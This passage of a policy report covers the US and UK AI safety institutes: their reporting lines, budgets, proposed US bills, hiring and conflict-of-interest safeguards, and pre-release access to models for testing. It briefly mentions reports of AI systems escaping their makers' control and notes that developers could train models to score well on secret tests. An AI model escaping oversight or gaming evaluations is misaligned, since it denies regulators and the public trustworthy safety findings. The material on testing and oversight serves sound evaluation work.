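| Host research body | Korean institute | Science ministry, with the host | National Assembly, in the national budget | Ministerial decision; change to the AI Basic Act to remove the legal basis |

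A statute also has drawbacks. If Congress had written the American mandate of 2023 into law, the centre would have needed an amendment before it could drop the authentication of AI-generated content and concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons. Some people would have welcomed that obstacle, but the technology changes faster than legislatures do, and a body whose functions are fixed in detail could spend years testing for the wrong things. A short law can avoid most of this problem by guaranteeing the institute's existence and setting out its general purpose and how its head is appointed and removed, while leaving the choice of tests to the scientists.

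### The US centre, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and rewrote its list of tasks. A press statement was enough.

In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) describes a career spent mostly in government research, including time at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office, and three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for federal agencies. He had most recently advised the deputy secretary of commerce. On paper he was well qualified to run a testing centre and to defend it inside the department.

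Fall resigned in July after about three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. If so, it is unclear why the government wanted a temporary head for its main AI testing body. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head as well. He had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, and according to Bennet the department expected to name someone "in the coming weeks". By 8 November the testing body still had no permanent director.

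The centre had more to do during these months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the vacancy with an executive order in which Trump asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review, a scheme in which the centre has a part. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News noted, when it published an Associated Press investigation of the centre, that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' compliance. A testing centre with a permanent director and a larger staff would be the obvious candidate to monitor it.

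The centre then got its third name in three years, CAISSI, at about the time Trump reorganised AI policy around the phrase "super intelligence". On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's task is to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

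Eight days later the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to Reuters' account of the story, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the first of the year's two directors left. Explaining the move, a White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

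In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre is still part of the Commerce Department, but its staff also answer to someone outside it. If its testers found that an unreleased model could plan an attack on a power grid, five officials could reasonably expect to hear first: Raman, who runs the centre for now; Lutnick, who runs the department; Kratsios and Cairncross, who help to manage the work; and Clayton, who coordinates AI policy for the whole government. Any of them could plausibly ask the testers to look again before telling the others. The White House wanted to solve a coordination problem, but an informal second reporting line is more likely to make it worse.

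### Is it better to be close to the president?

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House will politicise findings on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and in particular that officials might alter or mute results to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public interest.

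Others expect the centre to gain, because its officials may have more influence and perhaps more money if they work near Trump. This is a serious argument, because a standards agency struggles to get a president's attention. NIST's scientists are respected for careful measurement, and the agency usually consults for months or years before it acts. A warning about a model due for release next week has to go from the centre to the director of NIST, then to the commerce secretary and then to the White House, and any of them may decide that it can wait.

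Several weeks after the reported move, the centre still had about $10 million a year. Congress sets budgets on its own timetable, so it is too early to call the argument about funding wrong. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may ask for a better-funded tester of its own products because it sincerely wants good tests or because it prefers a friendly federal centre to a regulator, and the request alone does not show which.

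The critics have more evidence, although it does not show that anyone has altered a finding. The centre has stopped publishing its model assessments, so outsiders can't compare the testers' findings with the White House's later account of them. The reporting line is informal, so no document shows who may instruct whom. The Commerce Department has an inspector general who can investigate complaints of interference, but the Executive Office of the President does not. Congress still has some oversight, because Kratsios and Cairncross both hold posts that require Senate confirmation, and committees can question them.

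An institute can work closely with the government and remain independent if the government writes down the terms. For example, the institute could send its results to the president's advisers and a congressional committee on the same day, then publish a version without the secrets. The advisers would get an early warning, and anyone who wanted a softer conclusion would know that Congress already had the original.

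### The UK institute moves to the centre of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology the next day. The department was three years old and had housed the institute since its founding. A written statement in the House of Lords announced the break-up, and the changes took effect the same day where possible. When Civil Service World published *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026), the change was still in progress and the future home of the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, was undecided.

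Most of the department's science and innovation work went to an enlarged business department, and much of its digital work to the culture department. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, took responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI across the public sector and the institute. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI.

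Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, gives a good reason to think this location matters. The Government Digital Service had its early successes after 2011, when the Cabinet Office backed it and could force reluctant departments to cooperate. Burnham has now moved that service to the culture department, which has traditionally had little political influence. The institute, however, has moved to the Cabinet Office, which has the most influence over other departments. If the institute finds that a new model can break into hospital networks, the Cabinet Office can make the health department take the warning seriously.

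The reorganisation has also made responsibility for AI harder to follow. Ball reports that the business department took over AI adoption and preparedness and emerging technologies, while the culture department got the government's AI incubator. Narayan, the AI minister, now attends Cabinet but is not a full member, and in July it was unclear how much of this scattered work the minister would oversee from day to day. A consultant who works with the government expected to get nothing done before September or October while officials found out who they worked for. Narayan's speech on AI in October carried the names of both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

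Such disruption is expensive even when the new arrangement is better. 虎嗅网's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the abolition, cites an estimate from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, that setting up a new or merged medium-sized department initially costs about £15 million. That is twice what the United States spends on its AI centre in a year. Lost productivity costs far more, and an earlier British business department took two years to work normally after a merger.

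The old department also had faults. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed low morale, constant restructuring and too much deference to American technology companies and their claims about AI. Deference is the most serious of these for a body that tests those companies' products. But the move does not fully separate testing from promotion, because the Cabinet Office also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. Its officials could be planning a large purchase of a model that the institute, in the same department, has just criticised.

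The institute came through the change in better condition than its American counterpart. It kept its name and continued to test models. Like the American centre, it lacked fully settled leadership. In the summer of 2026 it still listed an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Support from the prime minister's office under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham has protected the institute, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also Starmer's adviser on AI. The American centre has the same legal weakness, but its government's intentions towards it have been less settled.

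### The law Britain did not pass

Britain came close to giving its institute a firmer legal basis, but the government shelved the plan. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a coming bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments on testing into legal duties. It would also make the institute an arm's-length body, a public organisation with its own leadership that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The first change would have secured access to models, and the second some independence from ministers.

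Arm's-length status would have had drawbacks, since part of the institute's influence comes from working inside government, with easy access to ministers and secret intelligence. Its staff might have found it harder to get an urgent letter to the prime minister. But ministers could not have moved it between departments at a day's notice, and its scientists would have had more freedom to contradict them. A legal right of access would have had fewer drawbacks, and the government could have created one without changing the institute's status.

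Narayan has since argued, in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, that capable institutions matter as much as laws (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The minister gave the example of the factory inspectorate, created in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created the inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors. The minister compared today's need for expertise with that period and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

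The history supports a different conclusion from the one Narayan drew. Before 1833 Britain had factory laws but no inspectors. The Factory Act of that year gave the four inspectors the right to enter mills and question the people in them, and set penalties for owners who broke the rules. The institute has over a hundred technical experts, but no law establishes it or gives it a right of entry. The clause that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill part of that gap, but the institute itself would still have no legal basis.

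### What the budgets can pay for

The US centre receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The British institute puts its own budget at £66 million per financial year. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October 2026, so the US centre's budget is closer to a ninth of the British one. The £66 million excludes some of the British institute's resources, above all its priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

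The British institute's funding is also more predictable than the US centre's. In the spending review of June 2025, the then chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the pledge comes to between £60 million and £80 million a year. With funding set that far ahead, a research manager can offer three-year contracts. The US centre depends on an annual vote in Congress, which often passes its spending bills months late.

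In October 2026 Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, added to the British sum. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises "an additional £120 million" for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The Treasury gave no annual figure for this money, although in the same announcement it promised £10 million "per year" for studying the effects of AI on jobs. Spread over one year, the new money would almost triple the institute's annual budget, but over four years it would raise it by less than half.

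The table below estimates how many technical staff each sum could support. The first estimate assumes that a technical specialist costs £200,000 (about $268,000) a year, including pension, taxes and office costs. It is an upper limit because it also assumes that the institute spends all its money on these specialists, which no institute does. The second estimate uses £660,000 per specialist, which is the British institute's £66 million divided by its roughly 100 technical staff. This figure also covers policy and operations teams, research grants, equipment and other support for the specialists.

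| Sum | Amount per year | Technical staff at £200,000 each | Technical staff at £660,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | $10 million (about £7.5 million) | 37 | 11 |
| UK institute, before the October increase | £66 million | 330 | 100 |
| Extra £120 million, if spent in one year | £120 million | 600 | 180 |
| Extra £120 million, over three years | £40 million | 200 | 60 |
| Extra £120 million, over four years | £30 million | 150 | 45 |

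These estimates are rough. The American figures are probably too low, because the centre can use NIST's buildings, lawyers and laboratories without paying their full cost, and other agencies can lend it staff. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, so its true cost per head is somewhat below £660,000. Even so, the US centre's present budget can support a few dozen specialists at most, and the industry whose products they test is based largely in the United States. Britain's October increase, spread over four years, would pay for more specialists than the whole American budget could support.

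Public money also affects whom an institute depends on. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the £120 million was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. At the companies' own prices, that could be twice the Treasury's contribution. The lab is separate from the institute and may have no need to judge either company. The same arrangement would be a serious mistake for a body that tests their models, because the companies could end it after an unwelcome report. An institute should cover its running costs with public money and accept from developers only the free access that a test requires.

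### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to change the American arrangement, none of which has passed. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

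The largest change for the centre would be having a regulator in the same department with legal powers the centre has never had. The centre could become the regulator's laboratory, be absorbed into it, or continue to work with companies voluntarily. The last option would be hard to sustain, since developers would have little reason to volunteer for a second set of tests. In any of these cases, a secretary could still rename or close the centre unless the final text of the law mentions it by name.

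The proposals differ in what they would require of evaluators. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a model, but evaluators would have no fixed level of risk to measure it against. Each decision would therefore depend more on officials' judgment, which would make it easier for companies to challenge and for politicians to influence.

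Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This would give the public the firmest protection, but it would also put the most pressure on the testers, because every major release would wait for their report and companies would complain about each week of delay. A centre with $10 million could not do this work. It would either delay releases or approve models it had barely examined, and the second is more likely because delays are easier to see than weak testing.

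The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch training and internal use as well as test the finished product. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would not begin before July 2028. Several generations of models could appear in the meantime.

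All three need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. They would also leave the new regulator under a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. Even if Congress gave evaluators legal access to every model in the country, they could still have an unclear line of command and superiors who can keep findings private, as the centre does now. To solve that, the final law would need a fixed term for the head of testing, a separate budget line, and a duty to send results to Congress and the White House at the same time.

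## Hiring technical staff and handling their ties to AI companies

All three American proposals would need many more people who can test frontier models, and such people are scarce. Most of them work for the companies that build the models, used to work there, or could quickly get a job there. A tester checking whether a model can break into a network has to get the model to perform at its best, or the result will be falsely reassuring. People mostly learn to do this inside the companies, because few universities have enough computing power and academic researchers seldom get access to unreleased models.

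An institute has to offer enough money, speed and freedom to hire technical staff, and it has to stop their former or future employers from influencing what they report. These aims conflict because most rules that protect the results also put off some candidates.

### Hiring outside the normal rules

The British civil service normally hires through open competition, which is slow. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), employers of AI researchers normally take one week from application to onboarding. The UK institute could not hire nearly that fast under the ordinary rules, and in 2024 it asked the Commission for help.

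The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires appointment on merit after fair and open competition, but section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. Stuart (2024), the First Civil Service Commissioner, reminded heads of department in a letter that the initial approval of an exception covers up to two years. The institute's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission accepts the general point, and its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

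The Commission then tried out what it calls Class Approvals. It agreed with the institute on the types of role and how to select candidates, including through technical and behavioural interviews, and let the institute hire a small number of people on those terms. After the institute reported back and the Commission checked that it had kept to the conditions, the Commission allowed more exceptions. Other organisations now use the same method. As a safeguard, the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, but that band starts at director level, so most researchers' appointments are probably not published.

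Because of the two-year limit, researchers have to think about their next job almost from the start, and their most likely employers are the companies whose models they are testing. The exception makes it easier to hire from industry, but also makes people more likely to go back.

Nationality is another obstacle, which the institute has only partly removed. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, it offers technical jobs to people of almost any nationality and sponsors their visas, while non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules. Security vetting is a harder obstacle. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but a researcher who arrives from San Francisco may be unable to work with secret information for years, and access to such information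 was one of the government's main reasons for having its own testers.

The institute also brings in people on consulting contracts and on secondment, where another organisation lends them. Both are quick and suit professors who want to keep their university posts. A secondment from an AI developer would be a bad idea, however useful the person, because the secondee would be testing models while expecting to return to a company that makes them or competes with their makers.

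American agencies have similar exceptions. A federal agency with a severe shortage of candidates can get direct-hire authority, which lets it skip the usual ranking of applicants. In December 2023 the government's personnel office extended this authority to AI jobs across the government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits for up to two years, which can be extended by two more. It does not cover staff of profit-making companies, so the US centre cannot use it to borrow an engineer from OpenAI.

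### What the institute can pay

Faster hiring helps little if the salary is too low. The UK's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which is ordinary pay named to fit civil service rules. In June 2026 it advertised its two most senior jobs, *Chief Research Officer* and *Director AISI*. The table compares them with its earlier advert for a strategy lead, a non-technical job. The pension figures are the employer's contribution at the bottom of each salary range.

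| Job at the UK institute | Advertised salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chief research officer | £230,000 to £240,000 | £66,631 |
| Director | £100,000 to £162,500 | £28,970 |
| Strategy lead | £54,415 | £15,764 |

The director and the chief research officer lead the institute as equals, yet the chief research officer earns at least £67,500 more. Governments do not usually pay the scientist more than the administrator, and the gap shows how far the institute has had to depart from normal civil service practice. The two job adverts give an expected stay of three years for the director and one year for the chief research officer, though neither period is binding. One year is very short for someone who will set the technical direction of a national institute.

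Even the higher salary, £230,000 (about $310,000 in autumn 2026), is modest by the industry's standards. In 2025 the leading American companies were already advertising base salaries above $300,000 for research scientists, plus shares. So the institute's best-paid research job pays about as much in cash as a company might offer a capable scientist who manages nobody. The US centre is worse off, because the general federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000.

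Some people accept the cut in pay. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK institute in 2024. One reason he gave in *Why I joined AISI* is that coordination is important and under-resourced. The institute can also offer work that companies can't match. Its researchers see unreleased models from several developers, while company staff mostly see only their own employer's. The institute's researchers can also publish, and they have no product to ship. This may well be worth more than a higher salary to a researcher who already has enough money, but it is less persuasive to a younger one with student debt and a company offer that includes shares.

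### Who works there and where they go

The UK institute has about 200 staff, roughly half of them technical. It grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

The UK institute's scientific leaders have come from companies and universities. Irving arrived with an Oxford professor (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, 2024). Its directors have come from government. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved up to run AI policy in the parent department, and Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ as interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and start-up founder who had helped set up the institute, became director (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top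 team*, 2026). This division of jobs gives some protection, because the director, who deals with ministers and the security services, has never worked for a company whose models the institute tests.

The American leadership team of April 2024 also came mostly from universities and government. SiliconANGLE (2024) listed the head of a university research institute's AI division, a Stanford political scientist and a White House official alongside Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI.

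It is much harder to find out where people go when they leave. The UK institute now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, but its careers page does not give their new employers. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on its strategy, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. These examples neither show nor rule out that many testers leave for AI companies. The institute could settle the matter by publishing each year how many technical staff left and what kind of employer they joined. It could do this at almost no cost and without naming anyone.

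The best-documented moves to AI companies involve politicians and advisers. Rishi Sunak, who launched the institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, joined OpenAI in June 2026 as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused the most trouble. Clifford had helped to build the taskforce that became the institute, advised the prime minister on AI, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in ambitious research. In early September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would join it in a senior international role. He planned to keep the ARIA chair, and the company said he would stay out of any ARIA business that concerned Anthropic. The chair of the Commons science committee objected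 because ARIA funds a good deal of AI research, in a letter to the government published by the UK Parliament. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he resigned from ARIA within days to keep his new job from becoming "a distraction".

Critics objected to what Anthropic had gained by hiring Clifford. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* pointed out that nobody had alleged he had done anything improper. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* argued that British start-ups would now have to compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion. Clifford's resignation from ARIA ended the double role, but Anthropic still has an executive who knows in detail how the British government thinks about AI.

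In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked the business secretary what assessment officials had made before approving the arrangement, and whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public jobs and technology companies. The second question matters more for the institute because a hundred researchers could move without anyone noticing, whereas Clifford was well known and journalists were watching him.

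### The safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost in candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden interests | The interests themselves | Small |
| Selling shares | Profiting from a favourable report | Friendships, beliefs, future jobs | High for early company staff |
| Recusal | Deciding on a company one has ties to | Influence over methods used on every company | Small for the candidate, large for the institute |
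| Ban on sharing secrets | Passing one company's plans to another | Know-how that people carry in their heads | Small |
| Waiting period | Going straight to a company with fresh inside knowledge | Jobs taken once the period ends | High, unless someone pays for the wait |

Everyone who works on an evaluation should disclose their ties to AI companies, which takes little effort. Disclosure alone is of little help, though, because readers who learn that a tester owns shares in the company under test know the report may be biased but still can't tell whether it is.

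Recusal, which means staying out of decisions that involve a conflict of interest, works well for an investor who chairs a board but badly for a senior tester. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a chief scientist who stays out of everything to do with one of them misses much of the institute's work. American ethics rules generally keep new officials off specific matters involving an employer they left in the past year, unless the agency gives permission. An institute that hires from Anthropic in spring may therefore be unable to use its new expert on Anthropic's models, which the expert knows best, until the following spring.

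Waiting periods are the only safeguard in the table aimed at ties to future employers. In Britain, senior civil servants need permission for outside jobs for two years after they leave, and the government can impose a delay or a ban on lobbying. Former ministers face similar conditions. When Sunak went to Anthropic, the *Advice letter* from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) limited what the role could include and stated that the committee's advice did not endorse the job. American law mostly restricts what former officials may do for a new employer, such as lobbying their old agency, and seldom stops them from taking the job.

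A company that hires a tester from an institute gets someone who knows which tests the institute runs, how it scores them and where they are weak. A ban on lobbying makes sense for a former prime minister but does little to reduce this risk. Only a delay before the tester starts the new job protects that knowledge, and AI changes fast enough that six months might be sufficient. But a researcher who works a two-year contract and then spends six months unpaid has in effect taken a pay cut of a fifth. If governments want waiting periods for technical staff, they should pay for them, as investment banks do when they put departing traders on "gardening leave". For a researcher earning £150,000 a year, six months would cost £75,000 plus pension.

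### Ian Hogarth's investments

The UK government addressed Ian Hogarth's investments in AI companies when it announced in June 2023 that he would lead its Foundation Model Taskforce and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Hogarth was a founder of Plural, a venture capital firm through which he had reportedly invested in more than 40 start-ups, many of them in AI (ITPro, *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?*). The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, included a note that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

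According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, officials found that four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had judged it out of scope.

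Under the agreement, Hogarth sold his shares at their value when he became chair, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale, so nothing he did in office could make him richer through those companies. This could mean giving up a large gain. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in the middle of 2023 and at more than $60 billion in early 2025. A stake worth £100,000 at the first valuation might have been worth about £1 million at the second, even after Anthropic issued new shares. The register gives neither the size of Hogarth's stakes nor the names of the buyers. It should name the buyers, because any rise in value since June 2023 went to them.

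Hogarth kept his job at Plural while he chaired the institute. He agreed not to share confidential information with outside interests, to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell investments in companies within the institute's scope. The UK government has published a similar agreement with another appointee, who had to stay out of all public purchasing decisions and leave any larger fund holdings unchanged.

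Hogarth's agreement dealt well with his personal holdings. It was weaker on his continuing work as an investor, since a venture capitalist who learns which AI risks worry the government will still know this when deciding whether to fund companies in neighbouring fields. The terms also suited Hogarth, who had a career and other assets to fall back on, better than they would suit an employee. A young engineer's only wealth may be unsold company shares, and a rule that froze their price two years before the sale would deter most such engineers from taking a government job. American law is more generous, allowing officials who must sell shares to take up a post to keep the gain and postpone the tax on it.

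### Paul Christiano's beliefs

At the US institute in 2024, the objection to Paul Christiano concerned his views on AI risk rather than shares. He had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models follow human intentions, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Few people had thought harder about how to test for dangerous AI, but he was also known for estimating a roughly 50% chance that AI would end in "doom".

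In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign if the researcher was appointed. They reportedly feared damage to the institute's objectivity from his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. One source said that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had rushed the appointment through without telling staff.

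The evidence for a revolt was thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not establish how many people had threatened to leave. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, suggested that the revolt might have involved only two disgruntled employees. Readers of that forum had a reason to play the story down, but the commenter was right that the reporting did not rule this out.

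Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order required. He also understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy, since they were used to carefully measuring things that already exist, and the institute was supposed to evaluate hypothetical risks. He said the secretary should reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

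Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment, and on 16 April NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him head of AI safety. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models, with a focus on abilities that matter for national security.

Divestment and recusal, the usual safeguards, would not have answered Christiano's critics, because they objected to his beliefs. But beliefs are not a good reason to reject a candidate. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely also makes an assumption, and nobody proposes to disqualify that person. A careful test method is better protection. A tester's beliefs have much less influence on the result if the tester writes down beforehand what would count as dangerous, and a colleague who disagrees about the risks can repeat the test. The influence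 of beliefs is harder to limit when deciding what to test, so an institute needs several people who disagree to be involved in that decision.

### Collin Burns's four days

Collin Burns worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to run the US centre and within days replaced him with Chris Fall.

There are two accounts of what happened to Burns. Anonymous sources told The Washington Post that he started work on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday (Slashdot, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). They said officials were worried that he had worked for Anthropic, and one said that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance. According to the Commerce Department, Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when it picked someone else (Mitchell,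 *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). A department official thanked him and said it had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated the department's version in July, when Fall resigned.

The accounts agree that the department chose Burns and then dropped him almost at once, but they differ on whether he had actually started and who made the decision. The department gave no reason, so the Post's explanation is the only one available, and the timing supports it. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Hansen's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the administration and the company were in a legal battle at the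 time.

Dean Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, wrote angrily that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, and that his country had rewarded him with "a punch in the face". If Ball was right about the shares, giving them up did not help Burns, even though it was the most that conflict-of-interest rules require.

There was a reasonable case for caution about Burns, because as head of the centre he would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models only weeks after leaving the company, and tests of its rivals' models too. But the government could have seen this from his CV before hiring him, and could have had a deputy sign off on Anthropic's results for a year. Removing him after he had accepted was the worst choice available. The centre lost a director with inside knowledge of frontier models, and other researchers in the industry were warned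 that a political quarrel with their employer could end their public career in a week. That reputation is especially harmful to the centre because it pays far less than the companies do. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) connected the affair with the government's wider difficulty in recruiting technical people.

### Useful knowledge or a shared outlook?

Institutes have strong reasons to hire from AI companies. People who have trained frontier models know which internal tests are rigorous and which are for show. They know that a model can do much better with different instructions or more computing time, and they can tell when a company's engineer is being evasive. Without such people, an institute would have to trust the companies' own accounts of their models, which is a much worse form of dependence than employing their former staff.

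Critics reply that people who have spent years at the same few companies come to share assumptions that no declaration of interests will reveal. These people may believe that someone will build ever more powerful models and that the only question is how to do it carefully. They may find an extinction scenario more interesting than a biased hiring tool. They probably have friends at the companies and will want to be welcome there again. There is some truth in all of this. The UK institute's narrow focus on severe risks matches what the companies' safety researchers tend to worry about, although ministers had their own political reasons for choosing it.

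But people from the companies have differing outlooks, which do not always favour their old employers. The witnesses who opened the Commons committee's inquiry in October had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. Christiano's opponents thought he was too alarmed about AI, a trait the industry is unlikely to want in an inspector. Former employees can be a company's harshest critics, partly because they know where to look for problems.

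On balance, an institute should hire many technical staff from AI companies. It should worry more about where they will work next than where they used to work, because a future employer can still reward a tester, whereas a past one cannot once the tester has sold their shares. Current rules do the opposite, covering old shareholdings in detail and barely addressing a researcher's next job. A paid waiting period for the few dozen people who see unreleased models would help most. Each test team should also include people from universities, the security services and other branches of engineering, and someone who has never worked for the developer should sign the report.

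## Getting access to models before release

An unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers, so an institute can't test the model unless the developer grants access. The UK institute and the US centre both rely on companies agreeing to do so. The EU has legal powers instead, though they are weaker before release than after.

### How an outside evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. They usually sign a general memorandum first and then settle, for each model, which version the testers will get, when they will get it, who may see it and what records they may keep. The company wants to keep its next product secret from rivals and foreign spies, and the institute wants to keep its test questions secret from the company, because a developer could train a model to do well on them.

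The form of access matters most, because it limits what the testers can find out.

| Form of access | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| An interface like a customer's | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | What it could do for someone who got round them |
| A version without safeguards | The model's full abilities | Whether the safeguards would stop a real user |
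| Safeguards that testers can switch on and off | Which layer of protection fails | Problems that appear only among millions of users |
| Internal documents and conversations with staff | How the company trained and tested the model | Anything the company leaves out |

A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be capable of explaining it. Testers who have only a customer's access may spend weeks trying to get past the refusal before they learn anything about the model's knowledge of chemistry. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had given the British institute much more access, including early versions of their safeguards, internal documentation and models with protections removed.

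Institutes that test a model before release don't normally receive a copy of it. They send requests to the developer's servers and have to trust that the model they are testing is the one customers will get. Developers often keep training until shortly before a release, so an institute may test an earlier version than the public receives.

Short deadlines also limit testing, and companies have a reason to set them when they expect a rival to launch soon. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days for some evaluations, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testing had revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months.

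Testers usually begin with automated question sets, which are quick and help them decide what to examine more closely. Specialists then give the model tools and let it attempt long tasks. If the model does badly, they have to work out whether it lacks the ability or whether they have failed to bring it out.

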